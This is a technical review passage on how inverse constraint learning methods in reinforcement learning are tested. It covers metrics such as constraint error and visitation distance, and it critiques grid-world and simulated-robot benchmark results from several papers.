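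The reference agents should use the same forward learner as the method under test. In a navigation task, Papadopoulos and Vouros measured average costs of 62.60 for an earlier inverse constraint method and 62.97 for VICRL, both of which train their policies with PPO. Unconstrained PPO agents had costs of 60.99 and 57.17 under the corresponding settings, and the two methods' costs varied by about 10 between training runs. These results suggest that the learned constraints had little effect, as does the fact that both methods earned about twice as much reward as the human demonstrator, who had a cost of zero. An unconstrained SAC agent had a cost of 49.15, so using it as the only reference would have made the learned constraints look harmful.

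How much reward a violation is worth depends on the task, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out, and reference policies don't determine it. That paper reports a "safe goal count", the number of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal and keeps its costs within budget. An agent gets no credit for standing still or for reaching the goal by exceeding the budget. The count works well for tasks with a clear goal, but it again doesn't measure how far the agent went over budget.

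Scores for the final policy also leave out what happened during training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports the total violation each method accumulates during training, because this total can differ substantially between two algorithms with the same final reward and cost. This matters particularly in inverse constraint learning, which trains a series of policies under constraints that are still wrong. Each of these policies may break the true constraint, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

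### Visitation distance

Visitation distance doesn't require the true constraint, because it compares the agent with the demonstrator. Gaurav and colleagues, who call it "normalized accrual dissimilarity", run the trained policy for as many episodes as there are demonstrations. They count how often the agent and the demonstrator visit each point of the grid they use for constraint mean squared error, then normalize each set of counts to sum to 1. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two resulting distributions.

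Each set of visit shares is like a pile of sand spread over the grid. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves.

In a row of cells where cell 4 is forbidden, the demonstrator spends half its time in cell 2 and half in cell 3. Agent A never leaves cell 2, so matching the demonstrator would mean shifting half of its time by one cell, which gives an earth mover's distance of 0.5. Agent B spends 40% of its time in cell 2, 50% in cell 3 and 10% in cell 4. Matching the demonstrator would mean shifting a tenth of its time by two cells, which gives a distance of 0.2. (If that tenth were in cell 7, the distance would be 0.5, while a measure of overlap alone would not change.) Agent B is closer to the demonstrator, but only Agent B enters the forbidden cell. A small visitation distance is therefore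 evidence of imitation, and a tester still has to check safety separately.

The score depends on the unit of distance. For the two walking robots, Gaurav and colleagues count visits along a line from −5 to 5, so an ordinary distance could never exceed 10. One rival method has an average score of 14.38, so they must have measured in grid steps or squared the distances. Scores from another implementation may not be comparable. The robots' grid also covers only one coordinate, so two robots with different gaits could have a distance of zero.

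Even a perfect imitator will rarely have a visitation distance of exactly zero, because both policies usually involve chance. A tester can estimate how much of the score is noise by collecting two batches of runs from the demonstrator and measuring the distance between them. Methods that use the score during training may also have an advantage on it. For example, the algorithm of Gaurav and colleagues stops once the visitation distance falls below a chosen tolerance.

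### Why a matching policy does not prove recovery

Even if a policy never breaks the true constraint, earns the demonstrator's reward and has a visitation distance of zero, the recovered constraint may contain no information about danger. The clearest demonstration is in Gaurav and colleagues' proof that their loop converges.

Let $J(\pi,r)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and as before let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrator's policy and $\epsilon$ the budget. The proof uses a constraint that is proportional to the reward:

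$$c_{\text{cap}}(s,a)=\epsilon\,\frac{r(s,a)}{J(\pi_E,r)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(\pi,c_{\text{cap}})=\epsilon\,\frac{J(\pi,r)}{J(\pi_E,r)} .$$

The constraint is a cap on reward, since a policy stays within the budget exactly when it earns no more than the demonstrator. An agent that maximises reward under this cap will earn as much as the demonstrator, and if only one policy earns that amount, the agent must end up with the demonstrator's policy. Writing down this constraint requires only the reward function and the demonstrator's average return, not knowledge of any place the demonstrator avoided.

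The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy has the same return as the demonstrator's. It then works by contradiction:

1. With finitely many policies, the loop must eventually settle. The last policy satisfies the last constraint, so its cost is at most $\epsilon$. The lowest cost among all policies found so far, which the adjustment step maximises, is therefore at most $\epsilon$ too.
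2. Suppose the last policy is not the demonstrator's. The loop found each of its policies by maximising reward under a constraint that the demonstrator satisfied, so each earns at least as much as the demonstrator. None can earn exactly the same, so they all earn more.
3. Under the reward cap, the demonstrator's cost is exactly $\epsilon$, which the adjustment step permits, and every policy found so far costs more than $\epsilon$. The adjustment step could therefore have reached a value above $\epsilon$, which contradicts step 1. The last policy must be the demonstrator's.

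The proof requires only that the adjustment step be able to choose the reward cap, so the loop may well return a different constraint.

A reward cap can allow unsafe paths that earn little reward. In the earlier example, a short path through a forbidden state earns 10 and the demonstrator's detour earns 9. With a budget of 1, the detour costs 1 and the short path costs 1.11, so the agent correctly takes the detour. But a slow path through the same forbidden state that earns 7 would cost only 0.78, so the cap would allow it. Tests in the original task won't reveal this error, because an agent that maximizes reward has no reason to take the slow path. If a new task raises the reward for that path to 12, the agent will take it through the forbidden state. When the demonstrator is optimal, the cap never forbids a safe policy, since none earns more than the demonstrator, but it allows every unsafe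 policy that earned no more than the demonstrator in the original task.

How much this matters for real methods depends partly on the assumptions. Gaurav and colleagues argue that assuming non-negative rewards is harmless because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are better. That is true if all episodes have the same length, but if some can end early, the constant favours longer episodes. They also defend the assumption of finitely many policies by noting that computers store parameters with finite precision.

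The uniqueness assumption is much harder to accept. An agent that takes the short path two-thirds of the time and the slow path otherwise earns an average of 9, the same as the demonstrator. It satisfies the reward cap but enters the forbidden state in every episode. Once policies can mix paths like this, the cap no longer singles out the demonstrator, so it would probably be a poor constraint in practice, even for the original task.

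A method's design can also rule out the reward cap. For example, the network in the robot tests of Gaurav and colleagues receives only one coordinate, so it can't reproduce a reward that depends on anything else. A network that receives the full state and action might come close, but a penalty on large constraints would discourage this, because the cap assigns a cost to everything that earns reward.

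Other constraints that are wrong outside the original task are harder to rule out. Hugessen and colleagues prove that, if the method can scale its constraint function freely, training under a learned constraint is equivalent to subtracting a learned penalty from the reward. Their improved penalty method outperformed an established constraint-based method on most summaries of feasible reward and violation rate in five robot tasks. They argue that the learned penalty can still serve as a constraint in a new task if it is rescaled, but scores from the original task can't confirm this. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat constraint recovery and the safety of the resulting policy as separate results. Gaurav and colleagues report both constraint error and visitation distance, and in one of their robot tasks a different method does better on each measure.

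## Running the test in grid worlds

A grid world is a map of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time from a start to a goal. The planted constraint is usually a set of cells that the agent must not enter. In 2022 Liu and colleagues wrote that grid worlds were the most popular environments for testing constraint inference, mainly because they are simple and anyone can look at the recovered map.

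### Setting up the test

The tester does the following:

1. Draw a small map, typically between 5 by 5 and 9 by 9 cells, and choose a start, a goal and a reward, such as −1 for each step.
2. Forbid some cells. At least a few should lie on the best route of an agent that ignores the constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator has no reason to change its route.
3. Compute the demonstrator's policy with the forbidden cells in place.
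4. Record paths from this policy. Give the method the map, the reward and the paths, but not the forbidden cells.
5. Compare the recovered map with the planted one.

The third step can be exact, which is rarely possible elsewhere. One standard way is value iteration, which gives every cell $s$ a value $V(s)$ and repeats the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big]$$

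until the values stop changing, where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in cell $s'$. The best policy takes the action with the highest bracketed value in each cell. A 7-by-7 grid with eight moves has only 392 state-action pairs, so this takes very little time. Liu and colleagues use policy iteration, a close relative, and subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, adjusting the multiple according to how the total cost compares with the budget.

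In a small grid, a planner can find the best policy under any constraint, so bad behaviour points to a fault in the learned constraint. In a robot test, a policy may also break the true constraint because the forward learner trained it poorly. For their grid tests, Liu and colleagues used policy iteration in place of the forward learner in every method they compared. Gaurav and colleagues trained both the demonstrator and the learner with reinforcement learning, which gives up the advantage of exact planning and takes much longer. On a 7-by-7 grid, their own method took about an hour and a quarter per run, and one competing method took almost eleven hours.

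Grid worlds make the inference easy, so a method's failure there is more informative than its success. A method can store a separate cost for each of 49 cells and doesn't have to work out which of a robot's many measurements matters. The forbidden shapes are also simple. Liu and colleagues warn that grid results are hard to extend to applications with continuous states, and Scobee and Sastry's method can't run on continuous states at all.

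### The number of demonstrations and the stopping threshold

Scobee and Sastry's 2019 experiment used a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves. One group of cells was coloured blue and another green. The method could choose among about 90 candidate constraints, each on a single cell, a move or a colour. With 100 demonstrations, it selected a colour, then a move, then individual cells. Its selections matched the planted constraints, but it missed the ban on moving up and to the left.

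The method stops when another constraint barely improves the fit, which Scobee and Sastry measure with the KL divergence. If $P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)$ is the share of demonstrations that follow path $\xi$, and $P_C(\xi)$ is the share that the model predicts under constraint set $C$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{\xi} P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)} .$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. They chose it over the raw probability of the data because that probability depends on the number of demonstrations.

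Suppose that, under the model, a share $q$ of runs passes through a cell that no demonstration enters. Forbidding the cell removes those runs and multiplies the probability of every other run by $1/(1-q)$, so the divergence falls by exactly $-\ln(1-q)$. With a threshold of 0.1 on this decrease, the value Scobee and Sastry chose, the method can mark any unvisited cell with $q$ above 9.5%. With a threshold of 0.01, a $q$ of 1% is enough.

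A safe cell can meet this condition by bad luck. Suppose the method has already found the true constraints and models the demonstrator correctly. The chance that $n$ independent demonstrations all miss a safe cell is $(1-q)^n$, and the method marks the cell only if $-\ln(1-q)$ exceeds the threshold $d$. The chance of a false mark on that cell is therefore less than

$$e^{-dn}.$$

For a threshold of 0.1, this limit is 37% with 10 demonstrations and about 1 in 22,000 with 100. For a threshold of 0.01 and 10 demonstrations, it is 90%, which is too high to be useful.

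The measured curves follow the same pattern, with each point averaged over ten fresh sets of demonstrations. More demonstrations reduced the false positive rate (the share of selected constraints that were false) and improved the fit. The calculation also explains why fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold gave a close fit but many false constraints. The method was fitting chance patterns in a small sample. A tester who looked only at behaviour would have preferred that setting because of its close fit.

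The demonstrations in this test came from the same probability model that the method uses for inference, so the method's assumptions about the demonstrator were exactly right. Scobee and Sastry's test with 16 people walking around an obstacle did not give the method this advantage. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and kept the threshold at 0.1. The method missed some obstacle cells and wrongly marked three empty ones. A lower threshold would catch the missed cells but could also add more false marks. With 16 independent paths, the limit above is 20% per cell even if people chose routes as the model assumes, so three false marks are not surprising.

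### False positives when constraints are soft

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) extended this test to constraints that carry a penalty but don't forbid anything. Each randomly generated grid has six penalised cells, six blue cells and six green cells, with the start and goal at least eight moves apart. The reward is −4 for an ordinary straight move, 10 for reaching the goal and −50 for breaking a constraint. In the random version, 10% of moves fail and send the agent in a random direction.

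A learned penalty is almost never exactly zero, so counting every positive penalty as a constraint would produce many false positives. Glazier and colleagues instead convert each penalty $p$ into a probability that the move is constrained, $\zeta = \text{sigmoid}\big((p-\sigma)/\sigma\big)$, where $\sigma$ reflects how much rewards vary in the grid. They count a false positive when the true penalty is zero and the recovered probability exceeds the true probability by more than a margin $\chi$, then divide the total by the number of constraints.

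With $\chi=0.2$ and sets of up to 100 demonstrations, their method almost never added a false constraint. But this margin is fairly lenient. A move with no penalty has a probability of 0.27 on this scale, so an invented penalty counts as a false positive only if it raises the probability above 0.47, which takes a penalty of almost $0.9\sigma$. They also picked 0.2 because it gave the lowest false positive rate. Raising the margin can never add false positives, so a tester should fix it beforehand.

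Glazier and colleagues deliberately did not count missed constraints. If several forbidden cells sit in a corner that no sensible path approaches, the demonstrations contain no evidence about them, so missing them shouldn't count against a method. The argument is sound for those cells, but it doesn't justify ignoring every miss, because a method that marks no cells as forbidden would then have no false positives. They also report KL divergence, which partly guards against this because a map with no forbidden cells predicts paths through the penalised cells and so fits the demonstrations badly. In their comparison on Scobee and Sastry's grid, raising the probability cut-off for treating a cell as forbidden from 0.6 to 0.7 reduced false positives but worsened the fit, because the method then marked too few cells.

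### Similar behaviour with different constraints

The 2022 grid results from Gaurav and colleagues are especially useful because they measure both the constraint and the behaviour. The tests used two 7-by-7 maps, Gridworld A and Gridworld B, with 50 demonstrations each, and results were averaged over five training runs. One comparison method, GAIL-Constraint, adapts an imitation method by adding $\log(1-c)$ to the reward, where $c$ is the learned cost, so the penalty grows without limit as the cost approaches 1. Another, ICRL, comes from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

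| Method | Constraint error, A | Visitation distance, A | Constraint error, B | Visitation distance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL-Constraint | 0.31 | 1.76 | 0.25 | 1.29 |
| ICRL | 0.11 | 1.73 | 0.21 | 2.15 |
| Their own method | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.26 |

In Gridworld B, GAIL-Constraint and the new method imitated the demonstrator about equally well. Their visitation distances were 1.29 and 1.26, a negligible difference given that the second figure had a standard deviation of 0.62 across runs. Visitation distance alone would therefore miss the gap in their constraint errors, which were 0.25 and 0.04. On a grid of 49 cells, those errors are equivalent to getting about twelve cells completely wrong with GAIL-Constraint and about two with the new method.

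The mismatch is reversed in Gridworld A, where ICRL's constraint error was close to the new method's but its visitation distance was almost five times as large. One badly placed cost on the demonstrator's route can make the agent take a different route while hardly changing the average error. Poor training could also be responsible, and Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that ICRL may need more careful tuning than they gave it.

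The next experiment adds a slip probability of 0.1 to Gridworld A, so the agent moves in its intended direction 90% of the time and in some other random direction otherwise.

| Slip probability | Constraint error | Visitation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.29 |

A small slip probability cut the constraint error by three quarters. Gaurav and colleagues attribute this to wider exploration, which is plausible for both the demonstrator and the learner. A demonstrator that slips visits safe cells beside its usual route, which gives evidence that those cells are allowed, and a learner that slips tries more of the cells that the method needs to rule out. At a slip probability of 0.5, the demonstrations were so noisy that the error returned to its original level.

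Visitation distance rose throughout, even where the recovered constraint improved. Some of that rise is probably unrelated to inference. Two batches of runs from the same policy also differ more in a slippery grid, and Gaurav and colleagues found that their forward learner did worse as slipping increased. A tester who used visitation distance to choose among these four settings would have chosen the one without slipping, even though its constraint error was four times the lowest.

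### Why recovered sets come out too large

Liu and colleagues planted constraints in four 7-by-7 maps and tested four methods. Three of them, the classifier BC2L and the maximum-entropy methods MECL and VICRL, produced policies that matched the demonstrator's well. But the constraint maps they recovered differed considerably from the planted ones, and in most settings were too restrictive. Liu and colleagues compare the maps visually, without an error score, so their results show this pattern but don't provide a ranking of the methods.

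Ties between equally good paths are one likely cause. Suppose a 7-by-7 grid has no forbidden cells, and the agent can move only up, down, left and right and must cross from one corner to the opposite one. There are 924 shortest paths. Policy iteration selects one best action in each cell, so if moves never fail, every demonstration from the same start follows the same path. That path visits 13 cells and leaves 36 unvisited, however many demonstrations the tester records.

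If we ignore longer paths, a maximum entropy model assigns equal probability to all 924 shortest paths. The central cell lies on 400 of them, or 43%. If the demonstrator's path happens to go around the centre, forbidding that cell improves the fit by 0.57, far above a threshold of 0.1, so the method would mark the cell even though it is safe. If the demonstrator chose among the shortest paths at random, ten demonstrations would all miss the centre only 0.3% of the time.

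The usual training loop can make this worse. In the maximum entropy methods that Liu and colleagues tested, each update makes the cells on the demonstrator's paths look more acceptable and the cells on the learner's paths less so. When the learner tries a tied path that the demonstrator never took, its cells come to look less acceptable and the learner moves to another path, which earns the same reward. Later updates have no demonstrations on the abandoned path to reverse the change. The learner's behaviour can therefore match the demonstrator's perfectly while more and more cells are wrongly marked as constrained.

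MECL and VICRL both penalize the size of the constraint, which should prevent this. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty had a limited effect but don't explain why. The reason may be that, in their formulas, neither version of the penalty sums over the whole map. The one used in earlier methods averages over trajectories, and the one in VICRL sums over state-action pairs in the data. A wrongly marked cell that trajectories no longer visit therefore adds nothing to the penalty directly, although a neural network may still change the cell's cost while adjusting other cells.

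A penalty over the whole map would have a different problem, because no penalty weight can separate true marks from false ones when the demonstrations support both equally. Forbidding an unvisited cell improves the fit by 0.57 if the model predicts visits to it in 43% of runs, whether the cell is truly forbidden or the demonstrator merely went another way. Rejecting the false mark in the example would take a penalty above 0.57 per cell, which would also reject any real constraint with weaker evidence. Marking a forbidden cell with predicted visits in 20% of runs, for example, improves the fit by only 0.22.

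Better demonstrations help more, and the tester can get them by making the demonstrator choose at random between equally good actions, starting it from several cells, or varying the goal. A fixed path is legitimate for testing how a method performs with poor coverage, but the paper should then state how many distinct paths the demonstrations contain, as well as how many runs.

### Grid tests from 2025 and 2026

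Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used four 7-by-7 maps in which the agent takes a random action 5% of the time. Their algorithm samples every state and action from a simulator instead of relying on a fixed set of paths, and estimates what the demonstrator would do in each cell, including cells far from its usual route. This avoids much of the coverage problem, but the tester must be able to query the demonstrator in any cell, which is easy with a computed policy and usually impossible with recorded human behaviour.

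One study compared a method that infers costs with one that only learns a correction to the reward. The reward correction reached good behaviour sooner in the original grids, and inferring costs had an advantage only after the rewards and randomness were changed. The main results report the policies' reward and cost, and show the recovered maps as pictures. The colour scales on those maps reach about 15 in one grid and 2.5 in another, so a tester would have to rescale the maps before calculating a squared error.

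In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) mixed demonstrations from two agents, one that prefers to walk on grass and one that prefers rocks. Neither can enter water. Their method, MOCI, receives 20 unlabelled paths, ten from each agent. It sorts them into groups, learns a reward for each group, and adds shared forbidden cells one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry did.

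On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI had a constraint error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum likelihood method and 0.36 for ICRL. On 25 cells, these are equivalent to less than one wrong cell, about six and nine. It would be natural to credit the modelling of two tastes, but a further test by Shah and colleagues points elsewhere. They reran MOCI on 50 sets of demonstrations, once with two groups and once with all paths in a single group:

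| Measure | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Share of allowed cells wrongly marked | 0.022 | 0.021 |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between sets, so the second group can explain little of the tenfold advantage. A likelier explanation is that MOCI learns the reward even with one group, while the maximum likelihood method takes it as given. If the given reward doesn't fit these agents, the maximum likelihood method would have to treat their preferences as constraints. The comparison doesn't test this explanation directly.

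Even MOCI marked safe cells that neither agent had visited. About 13% of its marks were false, and this is the figure to compare with Scobee and Sastry's false positive rate. The 2% in the table is the share of all allowed cells that were falsely marked. Shah and colleagues present a slight rise in this rate as evidence of robustness when the grid grows from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10 with the number of demonstrations kept at 20. But the larger grid has four times as many cells, so if the share of forbidden cells stays similar, even a constant rate means about four times as many false marks.

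## Running the test in simulated robot control

Inference and evaluation are both harder with simulated robots than in grid worlds. The method has to find the constraint among many continuous measurements, and the tester has to use reinforcement learning to train the demonstrator and every policy under test.

### The first robot tasks

In 2021 Anwar and colleagues tested their method, ICRL, on two simulated robots, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The standard versions reward forward movement, but Anwar and colleagues rewarded distance in any direction. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, so an agent trained only on this reward has an incentive to go backwards. They then put a wall behind the robot by forbidding every position $x$ below −3, so an agent trained with this constraint does better to run forwards.

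The method received 10 demonstrations for Half-Cheetah and 45 for Ant. Anwar and colleagues then ran each trained policy in two versions of the environment. In one, an episode ended as soon as the robot crossed the wall, and they recorded the reward earned up to that point. In the other, the robot could continue past the wall, and they recorded the average number of violations per time step.

ICRL and GAIL-Constraint both matched the demonstrator, while a plain classifier did much worse. The scores did not distinguish ICRL from GAIL-Constraint, although GAIL-Constraint's constraint failed when Anwar and colleagues later transferred it to other robots.

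### Five tasks with a limit on position

Liu and colleagues extended this design to five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that robotics researchers often use. Each task limits the robot's position along one axis.

| Task | What the agent controls | Numbers in the state | Planted rule | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | Two-legged runner | 18 | $x \ge -3$ | 1,000 |
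| Blocked Ant | Four-legged robot | 113 | $x \ge -3$ | 500 |
| Biased Pendulum | Cart balancing a pole | 4 | $x \ge -0.015$ | 100 |
| Blocked Walker | Two-legged walker | 18 | $x \ge -3$ | 500 |
| Blocked Swimmer | Three segments joined by two rotors | 10 | $x \le 0.5$ | 500 |

Swimmer moves forwards more easily than backwards, so its wall is in front. In the pendulum task, the cart earns 0.1 per step at or to the right of the origin. The reward rises to 1 as the cart moves left to −0.01, and stays at 1 beyond that. The best safe policy therefore balances the pole while keeping the cart in the narrow band between −0.015 and −0.01.

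### Building a task

Liu and colleagues follow their usual procedure of adding a rule, training an agent that knows it, and keeping only the episodes in which that agent obeys it. Choosing the threshold takes care. The tester trains one agent that doesn't know the rule and another that does, then adjusts the threshold until the first breaks the rule to earn more reward and the second can obey it and still perform the task.

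The informed agent uses PPO-Lagrange, which optimises

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,r)-\lambda\,\big(J(\pi,c)-\epsilon\big),$$

where $J$ is again the expected total and $\epsilon$ the budget. The algorithm raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the average cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise. In effect, it searches for the penalty that makes breaking the rule unprofitable.

These two agents are also the reference policies for judging the results, but Liu and colleagues plot only the agents' training curves and leave both out of the main results table. Readers can't tell from the table alone whether a violation rate of 59% is an improvement.

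Discarding the episodes that violate the constraint ensures that no violations remain in the data, but it can also change which situations the data cover. If the informed agent breaks the rule mainly from difficult starting positions, those positions will be rare in the demonstrations. Gaurav and colleagues instead check that the average cost over the whole dataset stays within the budget, which suits a soft constraint better. A paper that discards episodes should report how many it discarded.

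Liu and colleagues used five seeds per task and gave all methods the same network sizes and training settings. Each run took two to four hours on their cluster. The main comparison has 100 runs (four methods on five tasks with five seeds each), so repeating it would take roughly 200 to 400 hours of machine time.

### The four methods in the benchmark

GACL is the benchmark's version of GAIL-Constraint and doesn't use a constrained learner. BC2L trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, then uses the classifier's output as the constraint. MECL uses the maximum entropy model, and in continuous tasks it follows ICRL. VICRL uses the same model but learns a probability distribution over constraints, whereas the other methods learn a single constraint.

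For each state and action, VICRL's network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1. A sample $\phi$ from this distribution measures how acceptable the action is, and the cost is $1-\phi$. The distribution can stay wide where the demonstrations provide little evidence. Liu and colleagues train the policy to satisfy the sampled constraints, which they say makes the policy more conservative.

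### The main results

Each entry below gives the violation rate, followed by the average feasible reward.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0%, 3,478 | 47%, 870 | 40%, 3,025 | 0%, 3,806 |
| Ant | 0%, 7,214 | 0%, 11,956 | 0%, 8,546 | 2%, 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 100%, 0.85 | 58%, 5.73 | 73%, 1.02 | 39%, 6.64 |
| Walker | 0%, 28 | 0%, 49 | 19%, 127 | 7%, 93 |
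| Swimmer | 42%, 578 | 84%, 142 | 88%, 64 | 59%, 191 |

No method did best in every task. VICRL had the highest feasible reward in three tasks, but its violation rate ranged from 0% in Half-Cheetah to 59% in Swimmer. In Swimmer, GACL had a lower violation rate than VICRL and three times the reward. In Walker, GACL had no violations but less than a third of VICRL's reward.

On the pendulum task, all four methods, even the top-ranked one, scored worse on both measures than a very cautious policy would. Under that policy, the cart would balance its pole to the right of the origin for all 100 steps, earning 0.1 per step, or 10 in total, and never breaking the rule. Part of the problem may be control, since the best safe band is so narrow. But Liu and colleagues report that the agent that knew the rule learned to stay in the safe region, so control can't be the whole explanation.

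The differences between methods are also less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Liu and colleagues compare two trained policies over many test episodes, repeat this for each seed, and average the resulting p-values. This tests whether those particular policies differ, but a comparison of methods also has to account for variation between training runs. In Half-Cheetah, for example, they mark VICRL's reward of 3,806 as significantly higher than GACL's 3,478. The standard deviations are 512 and 417, so with five runs each, the gap is about 1.1 standard errors. In Walker, VICRL's reward of 93 has a standard deviation of 94.

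MECL's 40% violation rate in Half-Cheetah is surprising, because Anwar and colleagues had reported that ICRL matched the demonstrator with the same robot and the same wall. But their constraint network for this robot had a single layer of 20 units, while the benchmark used three layers of 64. They also averaged violations over steps, whereas the benchmark counts violating episodes. Even a comparison that uses the same settings for every method can favour the methods those settings suit.

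### Demonstrations that break the rule

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so Liu and colleagues also trained the methods on demonstrations that broke the rule. They made the demonstrator take random actions while recording, until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. As this share rose, the learned policies broke the rule more often and earned less feasible reward. GACL and BC2L were especially vulnerable. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

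Some loss is expected because of how these methods model a hard constraint. In the maximum entropy model, a constraint that rules out any demonstration gives the data a probability of zero. A single violating trajectory therefore excludes the true constraint, no matter how many clean ones there are. Neural networks weaken this effect because their outputs never reach exactly zero, but each violating trajectory still makes the method more likely to treat forbidden states as allowed.

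Random actions add violations to the data, but they also make the demonstrator worse at its task. A method might fail because of the violations or because the demonstrator earns less reward than the method assumes. To separate these effects, a tester could add the same number of random actions but keep only trajectories without violations, then compare the results. Reporting the share of *steps* in violation would also help.

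### Noise in the robot's movements

In another test, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise $\eta$ to each transition, so that $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\eta$, where $f$ is the simulator's usual update. They tried scale parameters of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They report that the methods generally handled the noise until it reached a threshold, such as 0.1.

Moderate noise reduced the violation rates of MECL and BC2L, which Liu and colleagues attribute to stricter learned constraints. Some randomness also helped in the slippery grid world of Gaurav and colleagues, where it reduced the error against the true constraint. A lower violation rate is weaker evidence of accurate recovery than a lower error, because a constraint can become stricter by forbidding more safe states.

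*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to all five tasks as standard. Its method lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 70%, and is designed to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. Like VICRL, it learns a Beta distribution, but it judges how acceptable a trajectory is from a low quantile of that distribution instead of from samples. At 70% confidence, it uses the 30% quantile.

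At this setting, the violation rate fell below 30% during training in every task except the pendulum, where all the methods struggled. Noise may partly explain the pendulum result. If it acts on the cart's position and the limit is still −0.015, a typical random shift of 0.2 is 13 times the distance from the origin to the limit, so even an agent that knew the rule could not stay within it.

The 70% confidence level and the violation rates below 30% measure different things, although Subramanian and colleagues present them as agreeing. The confidence level is the probability that the constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate is the share of episodes in which a policy breaks the rule. A loose constraint can still produce a safe policy if approaching the limit doesn't increase the robot's reward, and a strict one can produce violations if training goes badly. The guarantee is also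 one-sided, since a constraint that forbids everything would satisfy it.

For this reason, the reward results are at least as informative. On Walker with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. With the confidence fixed at 80%, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 200 and then 300 raised the reward, while the violation rate was still below 20% each time. A method should behave this way if extra evidence lets it relax needless restrictions.

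### Looking at the learned constraint

With 113 numbers in a state, nobody can draw the whole constraint. Liu and colleagues instead draw partial-dependence plots for VICRL, which show how the average cost changes with one measurement. If $x$ is the robot's position and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the other measurements in $n$ recorded states, the curve is

$$\mathrm{PD}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat c(x,z_i).$$

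For Half-Cheetah, an accurate constraint would give a curve that is high below −3 and low above it. Each plot also shows individual samples from the learned distribution and a histogram of the positions the robot visited during testing. Liu and colleagues report no numerical measure of error, so readers have to compare the curves with the planted rules by eye.

The histogram matters as much as the curve, because in regions the robot rarely visits, the curve mostly reflects how the network extrapolates. The average can also include impossible combinations, such as a position just behind the start with the joint speeds of a full sprint.

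A more basic limitation is that Liu and colleagues plot curves only for the measurement the rule depends on, although the methods are not told which one that is. A network could produce a sensible curve for position and still heavily penalise some harmless joint angle. Drawing the same curve for all 18 measurements of Half-Cheetah would reveal many such errors, since the curves for irrelevant measurements should be nearly flat.

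### Better constraint, no better imitation

Gaurav and colleagues scored the constraint and the behaviour separately on Half-Cheetah and Ant. They moved the wall from −3 to −1, which they describe as more challenging.

| Method | Constraint error, Ant | Visitation distance, Ant | Constraint error, Half-Cheetah | Visitation distance, Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL-Constraint | 0.17 | 8.02 | 0.20 | 14.38 |
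| ICRL | 0.41 | 9.50 | 0.35 | 7.50 |
| Their own method | 0.07 | 6.84 | 0.05 | 10.16 |

On Ant, the methods ranked in the same order on both scores. On Half-Cheetah, ICRL had the best visitation distance but the worst constraint error, at 0.35, only slightly below the empty map's 0.40.

However, the evidence for the reversal in imitation is weak. The visitation distances had standard deviations of 4.97 for ICRL and 7.49 for the new method, so with five runs each, the difference of 2.66 between their means is only about two-thirds of a standard error. The difference in constraint error is much clearer, at about four standard errors. The safest reading is that the two methods imitated the demonstrator about equally well, although one had located the wall and the other had learned little about it.

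Gaurav and colleagues attribute their method's weaker imitation to the forward learner. ICRL's agent spent less time at or behind the starting point and more time well ahead of it, so it found a better running policy. They argue that a better forward learner could make use of their more accurate constraint.

This explanation is plausible because the two methods used different learners. The new method used a PPO-Lagrange implementation from OpenAI, while ICRL used its own code. According to the published settings, the new method started a fresh policy in each of its five rounds and trained it for 200,000 steps. ICRL kept improving one policy for about 1.25 million steps. One could test the explanation by training a new policy under each recovered constraint, using the same learner and number of steps.

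### What a wall can test

A wall behind the robot is a useful first test because the method has to make the robot give up the easier direction. In Liu and colleagues' version, it has to do so without information about which of many measurements matters. But a robot that runs forwards from the origin is soon far from the wall, so its demonstrations contain little evidence about the wall's exact position.

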